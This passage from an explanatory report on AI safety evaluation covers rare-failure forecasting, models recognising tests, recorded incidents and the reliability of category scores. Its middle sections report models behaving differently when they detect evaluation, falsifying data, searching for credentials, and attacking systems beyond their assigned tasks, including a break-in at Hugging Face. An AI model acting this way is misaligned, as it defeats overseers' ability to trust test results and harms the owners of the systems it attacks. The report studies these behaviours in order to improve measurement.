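Neither past rates nor simulations work well for very rare failures. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, but it would happen about 100 times on a service with a billion conversations.

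If two models pass every test, their pass rates can't show which is more likely to misbehave in deployment, but a finer measure might. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. For example, two models could both pass a test of 1,000 prompts even if the riskiest prompt were 100,000 times more likely to produce a harmful response from one model (a one in 10,000 chance) than from the other (one in a billion).

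Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability of any single query eliciting a given behaviour grows predictably with the number of queries. They used this pattern to forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry at up to about 1,000 times the number of queries tested. The accuracy of such forecasts still depends on how closely the tested queries match what people later ask.

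Williams and colleagues suggest another approach for future work, which is to replay a larger share of risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns nerve agents, and one in 1,000 of these gets a harmful response. The overall rate is then one in 10 million. Replaying 100,000 nerve agent conversations would produce about 100 failures, and dividing their failure rate by 10,000 would give the overall rate. A random sample would need a billion replays to find as many failures. This method also uses prevalence weighting, but applies it to real requests instead of benchmark prompts.

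### Models that recognise tests

A past rate also has the advantage of describing a model that people were really using. A new model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it will after release. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, notes that a model may behave well because evaluators are watching, or badly because it has detected a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

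Models can often recognise tests. A study by Needham and colleagues, summarised in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), found that leading models in 2025 distinguished test transcripts from real ones better than chance but worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal representations of six models, with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that current tests of deception may be especially easy for models to identify.

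It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognising a test and acting on it as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator declining to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. This awareness could therefore distort benchmark scores much more for some models than for others.

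Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

The match was worse for a newer model doing more complicated work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, where another language model imitated the responses of outside tools. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. (The original traffic came from several models, so the last comparison is imperfect.)

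A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs for serious misbehaviour and 34 of Astra's, a drop of 53%. The drop was 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed signs of recognising a test, so stated recognition doesn't explain the improvement. A model could still notice a test without mentioning it, though. Again, the total fell while flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

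Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was more cautious, concluding that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in up to half of the samples, depending on the setting. Apollo also had only three days for testing.

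### Recorded incidents

Safety scores are hard to check against incidents after release, because the number of incidents found depends on how many people use a model and how closely anyone looks. Ten incidents in a billion conversations is a tenth of the rate of one incident in 10 million. Counts for individual models are also small, so if one model has three incidents and another equally used model has one, the difference could easily be due to chance. A study linking scores to incidents would need usage figures and consistent reporting for many models.

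Developers use incidents to design new tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. This result is useful evidence about whether Astra repeats a known failure, but it can't show that a score available before July would have predicted the incident, because the test didn't exist yet.

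The UK's AI Security Institute based another test on recent cases of models attacking open-source software projects. Astra took malicious actions outside its assigned task in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The rate therefore ranged from 0% to 12% depending on the scenario and its wording, and none of these figures is an estimate of the rate in real use. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the 12% could be too high if it attacked only because it believed nothing was real.

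### From misbehaviour to harm

Even an accurate forecast of misbehaviour does not predict how much harm people will suffer. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's responses would break the company's rules on harassment, but warned that its estimates were experimental and sometimes significantly biased. The figure also leaves out the effect of other safeguards, and a response that gets past them may cause serious harm or none.

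Yu and colleagues make some of these later steps explicit in a rough estimate of what copyright violations might cost a service with 1,000 daily users. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate by the share of requests that are relevant attacks (about 1%), the chance that a violation leads to a legal claim (about 0.2%), 3.65 million requests a year and typical damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. Several inputs are guesses or borrowed figures. They estimate the chance of a claim, for instance, by comparing American copyright lawsuits with takedown notices of all kinds.

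Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was about 14 times as large for Sol, mainly because Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of teenage users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A parent choosing between the two would care about the equal failure rates, while a health agency deciding which company to contact first would care more about the total potential harm. Yu and colleagues stress that neither figure is a count of teenagers who were harmed.

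## When is a sub-metric worth reporting if it adds little to prediction?

Sub-metrics have uses besides forecasting misbehaviour. Developers use category scores to decide whether to release a model and what to fix first, and customers use them to choose between models. A category score that barely improves a forecast may still matter for those decisions, but a noisy one can mislead people. Exam boards, researchers who want cheaper testing, and safety evaluators have different views on which scores should be published.

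### The exam standard

Three American professional associations in education and psychology (AERA, APA and NCME) jointly publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a set of rules for exams last revised in 2014. In the chapter *Validity*, they ask anyone who reports several scores from one test to show that the scores are reliable and distinct, which Haberman's criterion checks together. They also want exam boards to discourage readers from drawing conclusions from single questions or small groups of questions.

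The rules don't require a subscore to improve a prediction. The associations suggest estimating what each score adds only when someone uses the scores to predict an outcome. The rules also require anyone who combines scores to explain the weights, even if they publish only the aggregate. HELM, for example, would have to justify weighting its five benchmarks equally.

The best argument for strictness is that readers act on the subscores they see. *How Are Subscores Reported?*, a guide to exam reports, tells the lightly fictionalised story of Daisy, a ten-year-old who was above average in mathematics and exceptionally good at reading. One of her tests compared each subscore with her own overall performance, so mathematics looked like a weakness. Her parents used that subscore to press her school into recording a learning disability. Readers could misjudge an AI model in the same way. If it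 passes 99% of prompts in most categories and 95% in cybercrime, cybercrime may look like a weakness even if the average model passes only 85% there.

Noise matters most when a decision depends on every category. Suppose a developer requires a pass rate of at least 90% in each of 12 categories, and a model's true pass rate is 95% in all of them. With 25 prompts per category, the model misses a category's target if it fails three or more prompts, which happens about 13% of the time. The chance of missing at least one of the 12 targets is $1 - 0.873^{12}$, or 80%. With 1,000 prompts per category, it is practically zero.

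### Skipping or down-weighting predictable tests

Running a large set of benchmarks can cost thousands of dollars and take days, and developers repeat many of them throughout training. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, argue that they could often predict the scores instead. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly of capability, which left about three quarters of the table empty. Their method converts percentages to log-odds, standardises each benchmark, and predicts model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ as

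$$\hat x_{mb} = \mu + \alpha_m + \gamma_b + \mathbf{u}_m \cdot \mathbf{v}_b$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies from it, and $\gamma_b$ is the same for the benchmark. The last term multiplies two numbers for the model by two for the benchmark, and allows for some models being better at some kinds of task.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, they predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with at least 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. When they predicted from five well-chosen benchmarks, the median error across a model's published scores was 3.93 points. The second figure is somewhat optimistic because it counts the five benchmarks themselves as perfectly predicted, and because the researchers chose them using the same table.

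The method looks less suitable for safety. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the best single predictor of each benchmark, a set of safety tests had the weakest match, a correlation of 0.62 with a coding test. The median across all benchmarks was 0.97, although some of these correlations come from only five models. An error of 4 points also makes little difference to a capability score of 60%, but it could make a failure rate of 1% look like 5%.

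Predictions are also least reliable when something unusual has happened. If a developer accidentally weakens one safeguard, the forecast will still reflect earlier models in which that safeguard worked. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running even a predictable benchmark can show where a model fails, and that the results influence what developers improve.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, keep all the usable results and reduce the influence of near-duplicates. They give benchmark $i$ a weight of

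$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j k(d_{ij})}, \qquad k(d) = e^{-d^2/(2h^2)}$$

where $d_{ij}$ measures how different the descriptions of benchmarks $i$ and $j$ are, and $h$ sets how similar two descriptions must be to count as neighbours. The sum includes the benchmark itself, so one with no neighbours has a weight of 1, while five identical listings get a fifth each.

In a table of 148 benchmarks, using all the available results instead of a selection of ten raised the average rank correlation with held-out benchmarks from 0.804 to 0.839. The weights themselves did not detectably improve predictions, but they made the ranking more stable. When Lin and Lin listed a benchmark four extra times, models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with the new ones. (If models had results for only a quarter of the copies, the new weights did slightly worse, until the researchers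 calculated them separately for each model.)

This could help with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which rank models almost identically. If the rule treated them as duplicates, each would get half the weight of OR-Bench-Hard. An average of the three would then count refusing harmful requests only once, and readers could still see both results. However, the rule compares descriptions rather than scores, so it could also reduce the weight of two tests that sound similar but rank models quite differently.

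### What a correlation leaves out

Safety evaluators often want to publish every category because a decision may depend on one of them. Redundancy doesn't rule this out, because a correlation ignores how high or low the scores are. These invented failure rates for five models have a correlation of 0.95:

| | Category X | Category Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6% | 13% |
| Model 2 | 0.8% | 18% |
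| Model 3 | 1.0% | 17% |
| Model 4 | 1.2% | 25% |
| Model 5 | 1.4% | 27% |
| Average | 1.0% | 20% |

The five models rank in nearly the same order in categories X and Y, but each fails roughly 20 times as often in Y. A reader who saw only the correlation, or only the results for X, could think that all five were safe enough to release. In *Validity*, AERA, APA and NCME make a similar point about predicting outcomes. They warn that correlations alone are generally insufficient, and recommend regression equations, means and standard deviations.

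Evaluators should therefore publish the failure rates, but they don't necessarily need to test every new model in both categories. A straight line fitted to the table predicts a 20% failure rate in category Y for a model that fails 1% of prompts in category X, plus 17.5 percentage points for each additional point in X. In practice, the prediction would be poor because failures in category X are so rare. Distinguishing a 0.6% failure rate from a 1.4% one with 80% power takes about 2,400 prompts per model, while distinguishing 13% from 27% in category Y takes about 125. If evaluators can test only one of these categories and want to rank models, they should choose Y.

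The argument for testing is stronger when every earlier model has passed the whole category. The category then adds nothing to a ranking, and any prediction from past scores will be another perfect score. But 20 perfect results are compatible with almost 14% of future models failing, even if the 20 models are independent. If the category concerns nerve agents, one new model that gives usable instructions could be reason enough to stop a release.

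### When would the result change a decision?

A test can be valuable even if it explains very little variance. Suppose that 1% of models have a dangerous flaw, and that a category test catches 80% of flawed models but also flags 10% of sound ones. Suppose also that releasing a flawed model does 50 times as much harm as a delay, and that a delay is long enough to fix the flaw. Delaying every model the test flags would then do less than half as much harm as releasing all models without delay.

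Without the test, the developer releases every model and loses an average of 0.5 units per model, where one unit is the loss from delaying one model. With the test, the developer delays 10.7% of models, which loses an average of 0.107 units per model, and the flaws that the test misses add another 0.1. The total is 0.207 units, almost 60% less, even though the test explains only 5% of the variance in which models are flawed.

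Now suppose that releasing a flawed model does only 10 times as much harm as a delay. A flagged model has a 7.5% chance of being flawed, so the expected harm from releasing it is 0.75 times the harm from a delay. The developer should release it despite the flag, so the test result doesn't affect the decision. Evaluators should therefore be able to name the decision and the result that would change it, preferably before they run the test, rather than say only that a decision "may depend on" a category.

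Readers also use safety scores to make different decisions. MLCommons, an industry consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, publishes results for buyers, developers and standards bodies. A company building a homework assistant for teenagers may care more about self-harm than about copyright, and it can't choose a model from an average that weights those categories by someone else's priorities. This is a good reason to publish a category's score even if no developer would stop a release over it, provided the score is reliable enough to compare models.

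### Shrinking a noisy category score

Evaluators don't have to choose between publishing a noisy score as it stands and leaving it out. They can combine it with other data. The simplest method moves the observed score $s$ towards the average of all models, $\bar s$, and moves it further when the score is less reliable:

$$\hat s = R_s\, s + (1-R_s)\,\bar s$$

The 25-prompt category in the earlier example had a reliability of 0.625 and an average pass rate of 0.80. If a model passes 15 of the 25 prompts, its observed score is 0.60 and its shrunken estimate is $0.625 \times 0.60 + 0.375 \times 0.80$, or 0.675. A score this far below average is usually partly bad luck. Across all models, shrinking reduces the typical error from 7.7 points to 6.1. It doesn't change the ranking, because the same formula applies to every model.

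A more accurate method moves the score towards what the model's own aggregate predicts. This is also more likely to hide a real danger. Suppose the model does so well in other categories that its aggregate predicts a pass rate of 0.90 here. In the earlier example, the aggregate leaves a true variance of 0.00314 unexplained and the sampling error has a variance of 0.006. The observed score therefore gets a weight of

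$$\frac{0.00314}{0.00314 + 0.006} \approx 0.34$$

and the estimate is $0.34 \times 0.60 + 0.66 \times 0.90$, or about 0.80. A model that failed 10 of 25 prompts now looks exactly average.

The formula assumes that the gaps between observed and predicted scores follow a normal distribution, in which a gap as large as 0.30 would occur in only about one model in 600. More likely, this model has a specific problem, perhaps because its developer forgot to train it on this kind of request. A category score is supposed to help find models with such problems, but shrinking the score makes them look more like the rest.

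The formula also minimises the average squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates of safety as equally bad. That is reasonable for a ranking, but not for a category where a mistake could kill people. A developer also has to deal with a confirmed failure, such as a response that an expert has found to contain working instructions for a weapon, whatever the estimated pass rate is.

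A large gap between the observed score and the estimate is a good reason to run more prompts. If the model still passed only 60% of 100 prompts, the category's reliability would be 0.87, so the estimate would depend mostly on the model's own results. Shrinking the score towards the average of all models would give an estimate of 62.6%.

### Current practice

The number of prompts per category varies enormously between benchmarks. AILuminate has 12 hazard categories and, according to MLCommons, 12,000 private prompts per language in its official test, or about 1,000 per category if they are of equal size. The HarmBench categories in HELM are much smaller. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for an observed pass rate of 90%:

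| Prompts | Example | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | HarmBench, harassment | ±12 points |
| 100 | HarmBench, copyright | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | AILuminate, one hazard | ±2 points |

These margins assume independent prompts and a perfect judge, so the real uncertainty is larger. MLCommons warns of noise from automatic judging on an AILuminate results page.

AILuminate grades models from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard, based on the share of responses that break its rules. Grades are easy to read, but they hide small differences within a grade and exaggerate those that cross a boundary. *How Are Subscores Reported?* notes that categories like these can be less reliable than the scores they are based on.

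Most AILuminate grades depend on how a model's failure rate compares with that of reference systems. If those systems failed on 1% of prompts for one hazard and 20% for another, a model with the same failure rates could get the same grade for both hazards. A buyer who needs to know how often a model will fail needs the percentages as well as the grades.

A good grade also applies only to the conditions of the test. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models were rated Good or Very Good on AILuminate under normal use, but safety fell for every tested model when researchers used jailbreaks. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that version 1.1 tests only single exchanges and leaves out hazards, such as bias, that need a longer context. An overall grade therefore can't replace a bias test.

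Developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, often give percentages by category. Readers need the number of prompts behind these percentages to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for example, the score on hate drops from 94.3% to 86.8%. If each model was tested on 1,000 prompts, that drop would be 5.8 standard errors, far more than chance would explain, but with 100 prompts each it would be 1.8, which is not statistically significant.

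System cards could present sub-metrics the way exam reports present category scores. The report for Praxis, an American exam for teachers, shows how many questions the candidate got right in each category, how many there were, and the range of scores for the middle half of candidates. It omits that range for categories with fewer than eight questions and includes a warning against basing decisions on category scores without considering their imprecision. For the model that passed 15 of 25 prompts, a system card could give the count, a 95% interval of 41% to 77%, the 80% average for other models, and the shrunken estimate of 67.5%.
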